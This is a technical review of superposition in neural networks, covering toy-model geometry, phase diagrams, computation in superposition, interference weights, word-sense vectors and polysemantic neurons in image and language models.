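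The pentagon needs negative biases to work well. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so each active feature leaks into two others. For inputs with one active feature, drawn at random from five equally important ones, a pentagon of unit directions without biases has an average squared error of 0.064. Storing two opposite pairs and dropping the fifth feature is barely worse, at 0.067. The pentagon's error falls to 0.018 if every feature has a bias of −0.2 and the directions are lengthened to a squared length of 1.2, so that an active feature with value 1 still reads as 1. The trained pentagons also had slight negative biases, with longer directions to compensate.

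Interference increases the loss when two features are active at once, and as the probability $p$ that each feature is active falls, such inputs become rare faster than inputs with one active feature. For two equally important features in one dimension, dropping one and always outputting its average gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, while storing both in opposite directions gives $p^2/3$. At $p = 0.5$, storing both gives a slightly lower loss (0.083 against 0.104), but at $p = 0.01$ its loss is about 100 times smaller.

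### The phase diagram

A network may drop a feature, give it a dimension of its own, or make it share one with another feature. Elhage and colleagues mapped when each happens by training networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the fraction of inputs on which the features are active from 100% down to 1%. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They call the map a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

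They also compared the losses of three fixed arrangements: storing only the first feature, storing only the second, and storing both in opposite directions. It is easy to work out where the boundaries fall. If a dropped feature is set to its average and the second feature has importance I, sharing has the lowest loss when

$$\frac{p}{2 - 2.5p} < I < \frac{2 - 2.5p}{p}$$

| Fraction of inputs on which each feature is active | Second feature's importance when sharing is best |
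|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.24 to 4.2 |
| 10% | 0.06 to 17.5 |
| 1% | 0.005 to 198 |

Below this range, the network does best by dropping the second feature, and above it, by dropping the first. If the features are active on more than 4/7 of inputs, the range is empty, so sharing is never the best of the three options.

The trained networks followed this pattern. At a boundary, the loss curves of two arrangements cross, so the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other. Networks with three features and two dimensions also showed sharp boundaries.

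In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension, leaving out the biases, so he could search over all weights rather than only three fixed choices. He found that the best weights can change smoothly as sparsity changes, which explains a blurry region in the middle of the phase diagram. In some settings, the loss has two separate minima, and the better one can be much harder to reach through training.

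McGrath also found a new arrangement, in which both features point the same way with weights of about $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the network outputs the average of the two values for each. It occurs when the features are dense and both important. For equally important features, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, which is lower than for both alternatives when $p > 4/7$ and the network has no biases. With biases, dropping one feature gives the same loss, so the advantage over dropping comes from leaving the biases out.

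### What fraction of a dimension a feature gets

To study larger networks, Elhage and colleagues made all the features equally important and equally sparse, and trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much room each feature had with a quantity they call its dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\sum_j \langle \hat{w}_i, w_j \rangle^2}$$

Here $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Overlap with other features increases the denominator and lowers the score. A dropped feature counts as 0.

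For directions of length 1, the score depends only on the dot products:

| Arrangement | Dot products with the other directions | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | −1/2 twice | 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | −1/3 three times | 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5 |

In each case the answer is the number of dimensions the shape occupies divided by its number of corners.

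The 400 features' scores, which could range from 0 to 1, clustered around these four fractions and 3/8, the score for features arranged in a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). The networks had split their 30 dimensions into small perpendicular subspaces and arranged a few features in each. Opposite pairs were the most persistent arrangement, remaining the main one over a wide range of sparsity.

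Five feature directions in three dimensions can split into a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair perpendicular to that plane. The triangle's features get 2/3 of a dimension each and the pair's get 1/2, which adds up to 3. Features in the triangle never interfere with those in the pair. This may be why training tends to produce such combinations, since interference among many features at once would increase the loss.

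The dimensionality scores added up to roughly the number of dimensions whenever the directions were well spread out. Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, explained why in another comment included in Elhage and colleagues' paper. For evenly spread directions, a feature's dimensionality matches its leverage score, a standard measure of how much one row contributes to a matrix, and leverage scores always add up to the matrix's rank.

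Making features unequal first distorts these shapes and then, if the difference is large enough, replaces them with different ones. Elhage and colleagues started from a regular pentagon in which every feature was active on 5% of inputs, then varied how often one feature was active. When it was more frequent, the other features' directions moved away from it, and when it was rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Training often got stuck in the wrong arrangement, so they trained each network several times and kept the best result.

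Another version of the experiment added a ReLU to the compressed layer, which turned its coordinates into neurons. With dense features, each neuron stored a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both kinds. This version is flawed because the extra ReLU doesn't help the network store features, and training can bypass it, for example by learning biases that keep the neurons positive. A later experiment gave the neurons a computation to perform by training networks to output the absolute values of their inputs.

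### What the known features make possible

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and has no term for overlap, but ordinary gradient training still found overlapping directions. The experimenters knew the features, so they were not reading superposition into the weights afterwards. Several outside researchers, at DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere, repeated parts of the work and got matching results.

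But the setup also guarantees that overlap is useful, because there are more features than dimensions, the features are sparse and independent, and the network is trained to reconstruct all of them. A language model is trained to predict the next token, not to reconstruct a given list of features. The features it forms are often correlated, and the experimenter doesn't know what they are.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to appear in real networks. They were much less confident that the geometry would, and thought it might be "too elegant to be true". Later work has varied the task, the size of the network and the independence of the features, and the geometry depends on all three.

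### When sharing pays

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, changed the task. Their network doesn't rebuild its inputs. It has to compute a single number, a weighted sum of squares:

$$y = \sum_i v_i f_i^2$$

where $v_i$ is the importance of feature i. The network has n neurons, fewer than the number of features. Each neuron squares its input, and the network adds up the results and a bias, giving $\|Wf\|^2 + b$. Multiplying this out produces a term $\|w_i\|^2 f_i^2$ for each feature, as it should, but also a term $2\langle w_i, w_j \rangle f_i f_j$ for each overlapping pair. These cross terms are pure error, and they vanish unless both features are active.

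If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss at the best bias is

$$(\kappa - 1) \sum_i \big(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2 \sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2$$

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of $f_i^4$, which is large when most of a feature's variance comes from rare, extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and at that value both terms have a weight of 2, so the balance is the same as in the linear network above and overlap doesn't help. Above 3, an error in a feature's own strength is weighted more heavily than the same amount of interference, so sharing dimensions can help. At or below 3, the best network stores the n most important features and drops the rest.

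Sparsity raises the kurtosis. A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and uniform between −a and a when nonzero, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. This makes "sparse enough" a precise condition, but only for this network. A dense feature with occasional huge values could also have a kurtosis above 3.

Scherlis and colleagues study how a network divides its n dimensions among features. They call a feature's share its capacity, which is the same quantity as dimensionality, and the shares add up to at most n. At the best allocation, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than that amount even at full capacity. It gets no capacity if adding a little would reduce the loss by less than that amount even when it has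 none.

Among features that share dimensions in this network, the most important can therefore be at most (κ − 1)/2 times as important as the least important. With the uniform distribution above, this limit is 8.5 for features active on 10% of inputs and about 90 for those active on 1%.

They then trained their own network and the original one with three activation functions: squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed version of ReLU). The phase diagrams were all broadly similar, with features jumping suddenly from dropped to dedicated dimensions at low sparsity and a region where they shared dimensions at high sparsity, but the details varied. The original network had a large region where capacity stayed near 1/2, which indicates opposite pairs, while capacity in their own network changed smoothly from 0 to 1.

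The geometry also differed, with the shared features in the squaring network forming one large group rather than many small shapes. This matters for interpreting a network because small groups allow a choice of axes in which each neuron responds to only a few features, whereas with one large group every neuron responds to many, whatever the axes. So although sharing appears in both networks, the polygons depend on the particular combination of task and activation function.

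### Ten thousand features

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) returned to the original task but used 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input, and varied the number of dimensions.

Narrow networks represented some of these identical features with vectors of roughly equal length and gave the rest vectors of almost zero length. Adding dimensions increased the number of represented features until, at a critical width, the networks represented all of them. Below that width, the networks still represented more features than they had dimensions, so they used superposition even while dropping some features.

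The reason is a comparison much like the one for two features. Dropping a feature costs the same whatever the width. Storing it costs more when many features are active, because of interference, but less as the network gets wider. With an average of k active features out of N, the two costs are comparable when the number of dimensions is of order

$$k \log\frac{N}{k}$$

which is about 265 here, before multiplying by a constant that depends on how much the feature values vary. The trained networks followed this formula as Guo and colleagues changed k.

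Compressed sensing needs a number of dimensions of the same order, but it guarantees exact recovery. The critical width is only the width at which storing all the features gives a lower average loss than dropping some.

Guo and colleagues predicted the loss without assuming polygons, by treating the interference as normally distributed noise with an average squared overlap as small as the Welch bound allows. Their predictions closely matched the losses of the trained networks, though they were slightly too high for the widest ones. The noise calculation for a million random directions may therefore be a better guide to large networks than the pentagon.

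When some features were more frequent than others, the network stored the most frequent first. It needed more dimensions to store them all than it did when frequencies were equal, but its loss was lower.

### Correlated features

In a first experiment on correlated features, Elhage and colleagues linked features in pairs that were always active together. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair ended up at right angles. This makes sense because features that always occur together would otherwise interfere every time, however sparse they were. Features that were never active together ended up in opposite directions, where neither could cause errors in the other.

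When three linked pairs of features shared two dimensions, there wasn't enough room for right angles, and the network placed the two features in each pair side by side. If the features were active on more than about 5% of inputs, some pairs merged into a single direction, so the network stored only the sum of the two features and lost the difference between them.

Prieto and colleagues replaced these artificial correlations with ones from real text, while still using known features. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common words such as prepositions, and made each word a feature. They represented each passage as a list of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for each word that appears in it, and trained the same kind of ReLU network to compress these lists.

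Interference can also help a network, though in the earlier experiments it was an error to avoid or filter out. Suppose two features are always on or off together, and the network gives them the same direction with a squared length of 1/2. When both have value 1, each reading gets 1/2 from the feature itself and 1/2 from its partner, for the correct total of 1. The network has stored both features in one dimension, with a total squared length of 1 instead of 2. But if one feature appears alone with value 1, both readings are 1/2 instead of 1 and 0.

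This also works for larger groups of features whose values vary mostly along a few common patterns. A linear projection onto those patterns then recovers the features, and the interference supplies the missing part of each signal. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition because it needs no ReLU.

The projection also requires smaller weights. Storing N features at full length, with a ReLU to filter the interference, takes a total squared length of about N, whereas projecting them onto n dimensions takes only n. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, should therefore favour the projection. A very narrow layer should also favour it.

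The trained networks behaved as expected. With 200 dimensions, the directions for related words, such as verbs, names and sports terms, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but strengthened again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. When they used 12 artificial features correlated in a ring, the network arranged the features in a circle below six dimensions and in opposite pairs from six to ten.

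The months of the year form a similar ring in real text, because January appears with February and December more often than with August. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in the right order. A linear readout recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, even though no month's direction was perpendicular to all the others. The direction for "Christmas" pointed towards December's, which produces the helpful leakage mentioned earlier. If a passage lists every month, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the list does not cause a false positive.

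Helpful interference and ReLU filtering can also work together on the same feature. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an $R^2$ above 0.5 on real passages but close to zero when the network received each word alone. In 81% of passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of that word, while the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives in similar passages without it. At a threshold of 0.5, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words in a network with 800 dimensions, and another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

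Elhage and colleagues found right angles in data with a different kind of correlation, so their finding does not necessarily conflict with these results. The two features in each of their linked pairs were active together but took unrelated values, so merging them lost a lot of information. The correlations between words are closer to a few broad patterns that account for much of the variation, and sharing directions along those patterns loses less.

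Clusters and circles also occur in language models, so this matches real networks better than isolated polygons do, but it doesn't show that language models form their circles for the same reason. Prieto and colleagues describe a map that forms without any correlations between the inputs. They trained a network to predict how one American city lies relative to another, for instance to the north-west, using each pair of cities only once. A linear readout recovered the coordinates of unseen cities from the network's vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the two coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. The cities formed a map because the network was computing with latitude and longitude, not because a thousand separate city features overlapped. The two cases can look very similar in a network whose features are unknown.

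## Computing with features that share neurons

Computing a new feature is harder than storing existing ones, which only requires preserving values that earlier layers have computed. Suppose a layer stores "is in French" and "is a question" along separate directions, and the next layer must compute "is a question in French", which is 1 only when both are 1. No weighted sum of the two values equals this feature, even with a constant added. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear approximation is $f_1/2 + f_2/2 - 1/4$, which is off by 1/4 in every case. A single neuron can compute the feature exactly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$.

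Computing new features requires nonlinear functions, and a layer has only one per neuron. Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions than the layer has neurons.

### Absolute values

The absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues have a hidden layer of ReLU neurons and another ReLU at the output. Each feature lies between −1 and 1. Since $|f| = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-f)$, the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative.

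A network could save neurons by having one neuron compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2)$ and adding the result to both outputs. The neuron would provide the output for feature 1 when $f_1$ is positive and for feature 2 when $f_2$ is negative. But in either case, it would also add an equally large false value to the other feature's output.

Some trained networks used unequal weights instead. For example, a neuron can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2)$, with output weights of ½ for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2. If $f_2 = -1$, output 2 is correctly 1 and output 1 has an error of only ¼. If $f_1 = 1$, output 1 is correct but output 2 has an error of 4. A second neuron cancels this large error by responding to positive $f_1$ and pushing output 2 below zero, so the final ReLU sets it to zero.

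The second neuron can also handle positive values of feature 3. It then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 f_1 + 2f_3)$, with output weights of ½ for feature 3 and −10 for feature 2. When $f_1 = 1$, output 2 gets 4 − 5 = −1, which becomes 0. When $f_3 = 1$, output 3 is correct and output 2 is again pushed below zero, which causes an error only if feature 2 is also active. With three ordinary neurons for the remaining signs, the network computes three absolute values using five neurons instead of the usual six. If only one feature is active, with value 1 or −1, the worst error is ¼.

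Elhage and colleagues took such results as a hint that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. But their example saves only a few neurons, and its inputs don't overlap.

### The AND of every pair

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a layer that saves far more. Its inputs are N features with values 0 or 1, and it computes the AND of every pair. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so one neuron per pair would take half a million neurons. Their construction works as follows:

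1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, including each feature with probability q and giving every connection a weight of 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron then outputs 0 if none or one of its features is active, 1 if two are, and 2 if three are.
3. To read the AND of features i and j, average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

With 10,000 neurons and q = 0.1, each neuron connects to about 100 of the 1,000 features and so takes part in reading about 4,950 pairs. Each pair has about 100 neurons in common. If three features are active, there are three cases for a given pair:

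- Both members are active. All the shared neurons output 1, and the tenth of them that also connect to the third active feature output 2. The average is 1.1.
- One member is active. A shared neuron fires only if it also connects to one of the other two active features, and the average is 0.2.
- Neither is active. A shared neuron has to connect to at least two of the three active features, and the average is 0.03.

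Readings for individual pairs typically differ from these averages by a few hundredths, so a threshold around 0.6 nearly always gives the right answer. There are 50 times as many pairs as neurons in the layer.

Lowering q would reduce the errors, but also the number of neurons each pair shares, which is $nq^2$ on average. Hänni and colleagues set q to $\log^2 N/\sqrt{n}$, which leaves about $\log^4 N$ shared neurons per pair. For a fixed number of active features, about $\log^8 N/\varepsilon^2$ neurons are then enough to keep every reading within ε. This number grows very slowly with N, but Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 N$ is already about 25 billion for a million features, so the theorem has little bearing on layers of realistic size.

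Hänni and colleagues also show that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. The readout for a pair adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs. With standard normal weights and only these two features active, the first group averages 0.80 and the second 0.33. If only one of the two is active, both groups average 0.40 and cancel. A researcher could therefore find a readout for "is a question in French" in a layer that never learned to compute it, even if no later layer uses it.

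So far each input feature has had its own coordinate. If the features share dimensions, a single weight matrix can both read each one along its nearly orthogonal direction and apply the random connections. Interference between the features adds to the errors, so the layer has to be wider. The theorem for this case gives a width of order $\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors, although the paper's abstract gives $N^{2/3}$.

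Stacking such layers is harder because small errors in one layer feed into the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that move the readings back towards 0 or 1. A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can imitate a deep logical circuit with N features per layer, on nearly all inputs with few active features at every step. Its width is about $N^{2/3}k^2$, again apart from logarithmic factors. If real networks correct errors in this way, small changes to an activation vector should have little effect on the output. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments that found this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, but they call it only weak evidence. Other mechanisms could presumably produce the same insensitivity.

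### Why computing needs more width than storing

The all-pairs layer computes one fixed function. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers networks with a fixed architecture whose weights can be set to compute any function in a large family.

The simplest such family is the set of permutations. The network receives N features in superposition and must move each feature's value to the direction the permutation assigns to it. Each of the N! permutations needs different weights, because only the weights can vary, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2 N!$ bits.

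For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits. A single n-by-n matrix with 8 bits per weight can hold that many only if n is at least 1,520. For a trillion features, n must be at least about 2.2 million, which is 1,400 times as large. If the features only need to be stored, the simplest guarantee with two active features and an error of 0.5 requires about 900 dimensions for a million features and only twice that for a trillion.

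The same counting works for ANDs. Suppose the network must compute any ordered list of $N'$ ANDs, each of two chosen inputs. There are so many possible lists that specifying one takes on the order of $N' \log N'$ bits, and the width must be at least of order

$$\sqrt{N' \log N'}$$

Storing the $N'$ results requires a width of only about $\log N'$, but $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features for these families.

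The lower bound on bits holds for any activation function, even if the network gets a fixed fraction of inputs wrong, as long as that fraction is below one half. To turn it into a bound on width, Adler and Shavit assume a constant number of bits per weight, square weight matrices and a fixed number of layers. The features are 0 or 1, with at most two active. The proven lower bound is weaker if the outputs can be in any order, because much of the information in the weights specifies which output each result goes to.

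The all-pairs layer doesn't break this bound, even though it makes about $N^2/2$ ANDs readable with far fewer than N neurons. There is only one all-pairs function, so its weights don't have to encode a choice from a family of functions. Hänni and colleagues also don't count the weights of the readouts. The extra weights are needed to select particular ANDs and write them into the next layer in a given order.

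Adler and Shavit come close to their own bound with a construction that uses about $\sqrt{N'}\log N'$ neurons and makes no errors. It assigns a random set of neurons to most outputs, whereas the all-pairs layer assigns one to each input and reads an AND where two sets overlap. Each neuron in an AND's set adds the AND's two inputs, and a bias of −1 leaves a signal only if both are active. Further steps average over the set and remove the noise from overlaps with other sets. This works best when each input contributes to few outputs, so they treat heavily used inputs separately.

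They also report that later work with Dan Alistarh (2025) found this kind of routing in small networks trained by gradient descent. But the construction needs a much wider network as more features become active. With $v$ active inputs, the width grows by a factor of order $v2^v \log N$, and $v2^v$ is about 10,000 for ten active inputs.

### One hundred ReLUs with fifty neurons

Whether training produces computation in superposition is a separate question, and the best-known example turned out to be misleading. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) used a small network to test a method for splitting weights into components. The network had 50 neurons and was trained to output $f_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(f_i)$ for each of 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1.

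A network that computes 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest is the natural baseline. An ignored ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when its feature is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and spread each feature's computation across several neurons. Braun and colleagues described it as performing more computations than it had neurons. They called this "compressed computation" because they suspected it might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, but they did not settle the question.

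Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. The network stored its 100 features along fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and the residual stream carried them to the output, where the network read them along the same directions. Because those directions overlap slightly, each output received a little of every other feature. The neurons had to correct for this as well as compute the ReLUs, so their actual target was

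$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) + Mf$$

where the entries of the matrix M that mix different features are the overlaps with their signs reversed.

Including M seems to make the task harder, but it allowed the network to beat the baseline. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. Replacing M with random numbers brought the advantage back, and it grew with the size of those numbers up to a point. To test whether M had helped the network find a solution to the ReLU task that it couldn't find otherwise, they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. The loss immediately returned to the baseline.

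The connection strengths between features in the trained network also closely followed the entries of M. Sharing neurons makes features leak into each other's outputs, and some of that leakage was apparently part of the right answer. Bhagat and colleagues didn't fully explain the solution, and the weights they built from M alone beat the baseline by less than the trained weights did. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars. But the effect of removing M is hard to reconcile with the idea that the original network had learned an efficient way to compute 100 ReLUs.

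Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, got a shared solution without any mixing. They removed the residual stream, so that the target was $\mathrm{ReLU}(f)$, and made each feature active on 2% of inputs. The network still computed half the functions and ignored the others when trained on squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Stefan Heimersheim worked on all three papers.

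Raising errors to the fourth power penalises large errors much more heavily than squaring does. An error of 1 on one feature and none on another gives a total squared error of 1, while errors of 0.8 on both give 1.28, so squared error favours ignoring one feature. With fourth powers the totals are 1 and 0.82, which favours computing both poorly. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of solution.

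In this solution, each feature has large positive weights to 5–7 neurons and small negative weights to the others, and 10–12 features share each neuron. To test whether the set of neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put one feature's activations on another feature's neurons. For every pair of features with the same number of neurons, the second feature then had the largest output.

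The weights can also be approximated by hand from each feature's set of neurons and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the set, one for the others and a scale for the readout. The resulting network's loss is 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 26 times for the best baseline without sharing. Randomly generated sets work about as well if they are all the same size, every neuron is in the same number of sets and the overlaps are small.

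This is much better evidence of computation in superposition than the original network provided, and the sets resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. But the network computes ReLUs of single features rather than ANDs, has only one hidden layer and systematically underestimates active features, which limits interference. It also depends on an unusual loss that language-model training doesn't use. Squared error doesn't always prevent sharing, though. The absolute-value networks shared neurons under it, perhaps because they had a ReLU at the output that removed negative interference, which this network lacks.

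### Interference weights

Sharing also makes a network's weights difficult to interpret, even for someone who knows every feature direction. Suppose that one layer writes feature j along $w_j$, a weight matrix A connects it to the next layer, and the next layer reads feature i with the vector $v_i$. The strength of the connection from j to i is then

$$U_{ij} = \langle v_i, A w_j \rangle$$

$U_{ij}$ is rarely zero, even when a connection between the two features serves no purpose, so listing these connections isn't enough to identify the circuit, meaning which features the network uses to compute which others. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the term "interference weights" for connections that exist only because directions overlap.

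The pentagon network, for example, is trained to copy each of five features to its own output, which takes five connections. If the feature directions have length 1, these connections have strength 1, but the network also has ten connections of strength 0.31 and ten of −0.81. These extra twenty correspond to nothing in the task, so an account of what the network learned to do should leave them out. They still affect the output, though, so a complete account of the network's behaviour, including its mistakes, has to include them.

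The useful connections are the largest in the pentagon, but not in every network. Olah and colleagues trained networks to compress 128 features into 16 dimensions and then compute weighted sums of them, with some of the intended weights large and others small. The weak but useful connections were about as strong as the interference, so no cutoff could separate the two. They had seen a similar mixture in a one-layer language model, among the connections from a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) to the tokens it made more likely.

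Training a second network from a different random start can help distinguish useful connections from interference, because the useful ones tend to recur while much of the interference changes. Another approach is to delete each connection and measure how much the loss rises. This takes a lot of computation for large models, since ten million features in each of two layers have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues tried measures that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect on typical inputs, and found that these could identify connections responsible for much of the improvement in loss. They describe all of these results as preliminary. Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other on a single input, avoid much of the problem but don't give a general account of the network.

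Even a perfect filter for interference might not separate the circuits, because several circuits can share one weight. If two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$, and the network has to double both, it can do so with a single weight of 2. A method that splits each weight into a sum of separate weights for each feature couldn't separate these circuits, because the 2 is not such a sum.

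## Word vectors and neurons in trained networks

Researchers have looked for two signs of superposition in word vectors, image classifiers and language models, where nobody chose the features in advance. The first is vectors that can each be written as a combination of a few directions, taken from a set that has more directions than the space has dimensions. The second is neurons that respond to unrelated things.

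### The senses of "tie"

A word vector represents a word as a list of numbers, which a program learns from the other words that tend to appear nearby. Common methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each spelling a single vector, so "tie" has the same vector in a text about shirts as in one about football. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, a preprint that became a journal article in 2018, proposed that this vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

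$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{drawn match}} + \dots$$

Under a simplified model of how text arises, a word's vector is provably a linear function of the average of the vectors of the words around it. The average over all occurrences of "tie" is a weighted average of the averages for each sense, with each sense weighted by how often it occurs. The weight $\alpha_1$ is therefore the share of occurrences in which "tie" means the article of clothing.

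To test this, they made artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with one invented token, and trained a vector for that token. With 1,000 pairs, the GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums. (Cosine similarity is the dot product after rescaling both vectors to length 1.) With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77. Vectors from another method averaged only 0.72 with 1,000 pairs.

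For real words, they built a rough vector for each sense from its dictionary definition and example sentences. The cosine between a word's vector and the space spanned by its sense vectors averaged between 0.72 and 0.76. A random 300-dimensional vector would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the space spanned by three sense vectors.

Both tests start from known senses. To find senses without a dictionary, Arora and colleagues used sparse coding, which looks for one set of directions that can rebuild every word:

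$$v_{\text{word}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i w_i, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } f_i \text{ nonzero}$$

The procedure alternates between choosing the values $f_i$ for each word and adjusting the directions $w_i$ to reduce the total squared error. A single vector can be split into a sum in endlessly many ways, so the procedure depends on words sharing directions. For example, a clothing direction that helps rebuild "tie" also has to help rebuild "shoe" and "jacket". The vectors had 300 dimensions, and the best results came from using about 2,000 directions, with each word using at most five.

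These are the five directions for "tie":

| Nearest words | Apparent subject |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | clothing |
| season, teams, winning | sports leagues |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | drawn matches |
| wires, cables, wiring | cables |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | opera singers |

The opera singer direction is evidently a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two directions for a word often are. Allowing more than five directions per word mostly added noise. Still, when their program had to pick out a word's true senses from a list of 20, it did about as well as non-native English speakers.

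A method that allows one vector per spelling has to average the senses, however many dimensions it has, so the mixture of senses isn't itself evidence of superposition. The evidence is that the 300-dimensional space contains about 2,000 directions, of which any word uses only a few. Compressed sensing suggests that those few can be recovered in principle, since the number of dimensions needed is roughly a constant times $k \log(N/k)$, and $k \log(N/k)$ is about 30 here.

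Arora and colleagues did not choose the number 2,000 arbitrarily. When they ran the procedure again from different random starts, many of the same directions came back, so merging the sets and removing duplicates still left about 2,000. They discarded about 100 directions that had no clear meaning. It is also unclear how far this applies to activation vectors, which change with the context and which later layers have to use. A word vector is the same in every sentence, and the method that produced it has no later layers.

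### Cats, cars and dogs

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Many neurons responded to one clear subject, such as curves at a particular angle or dog heads, but one neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Perhaps the things this neuron responds to look alike in some way that people overlook. To check, the researchers used images optimised to make the neuron respond strongly. These images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a shape common to all three.

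Olah and colleagues base their argument for superposition on a different example from the same network. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron, and the car signal spreads over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network had separated cars from dogs before mixing them, the mixing can't be due to a failure to tell them apart. They conclude that sharing saves neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still distinguish a car from a dog as long as a photograph doesn't show both.

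That is a reasonable inference, but they didn't measure how accurately a later layer could recover the car signal or show that the layer was short of neurons. They also call their broader claims about features and circuits speculative.

### Phrases read from a few neurons

Language models have similar neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, reports that Geva and colleagues (2020) found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small model. For superposition, a readout must also be able to recover the individual features from such neurons.

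In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested this in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for more than 100 properties, including the language of a text, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a named person.

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from an activation vector. An ordinary linear probe can use every neuron in a layer, while a sparse probe can use only a fixed number, sometimes just one. They first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the property, then trained probes on smaller and smaller sets of these neurons. For very small sets, they could also use an algorithm that provably finds the best set.

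The clearest evidence of superposition came from 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". The models receive each one as two tokens, although it means something quite different from its parts. For each compound word, the researchers collected 2,000 passages that ended with it. They compared these with 4,000 passages that ended with the first word followed by something else, and 4,000 that ended with the second word preceded by something else.

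Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but in a wider sample of text the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but in 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the fragment "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

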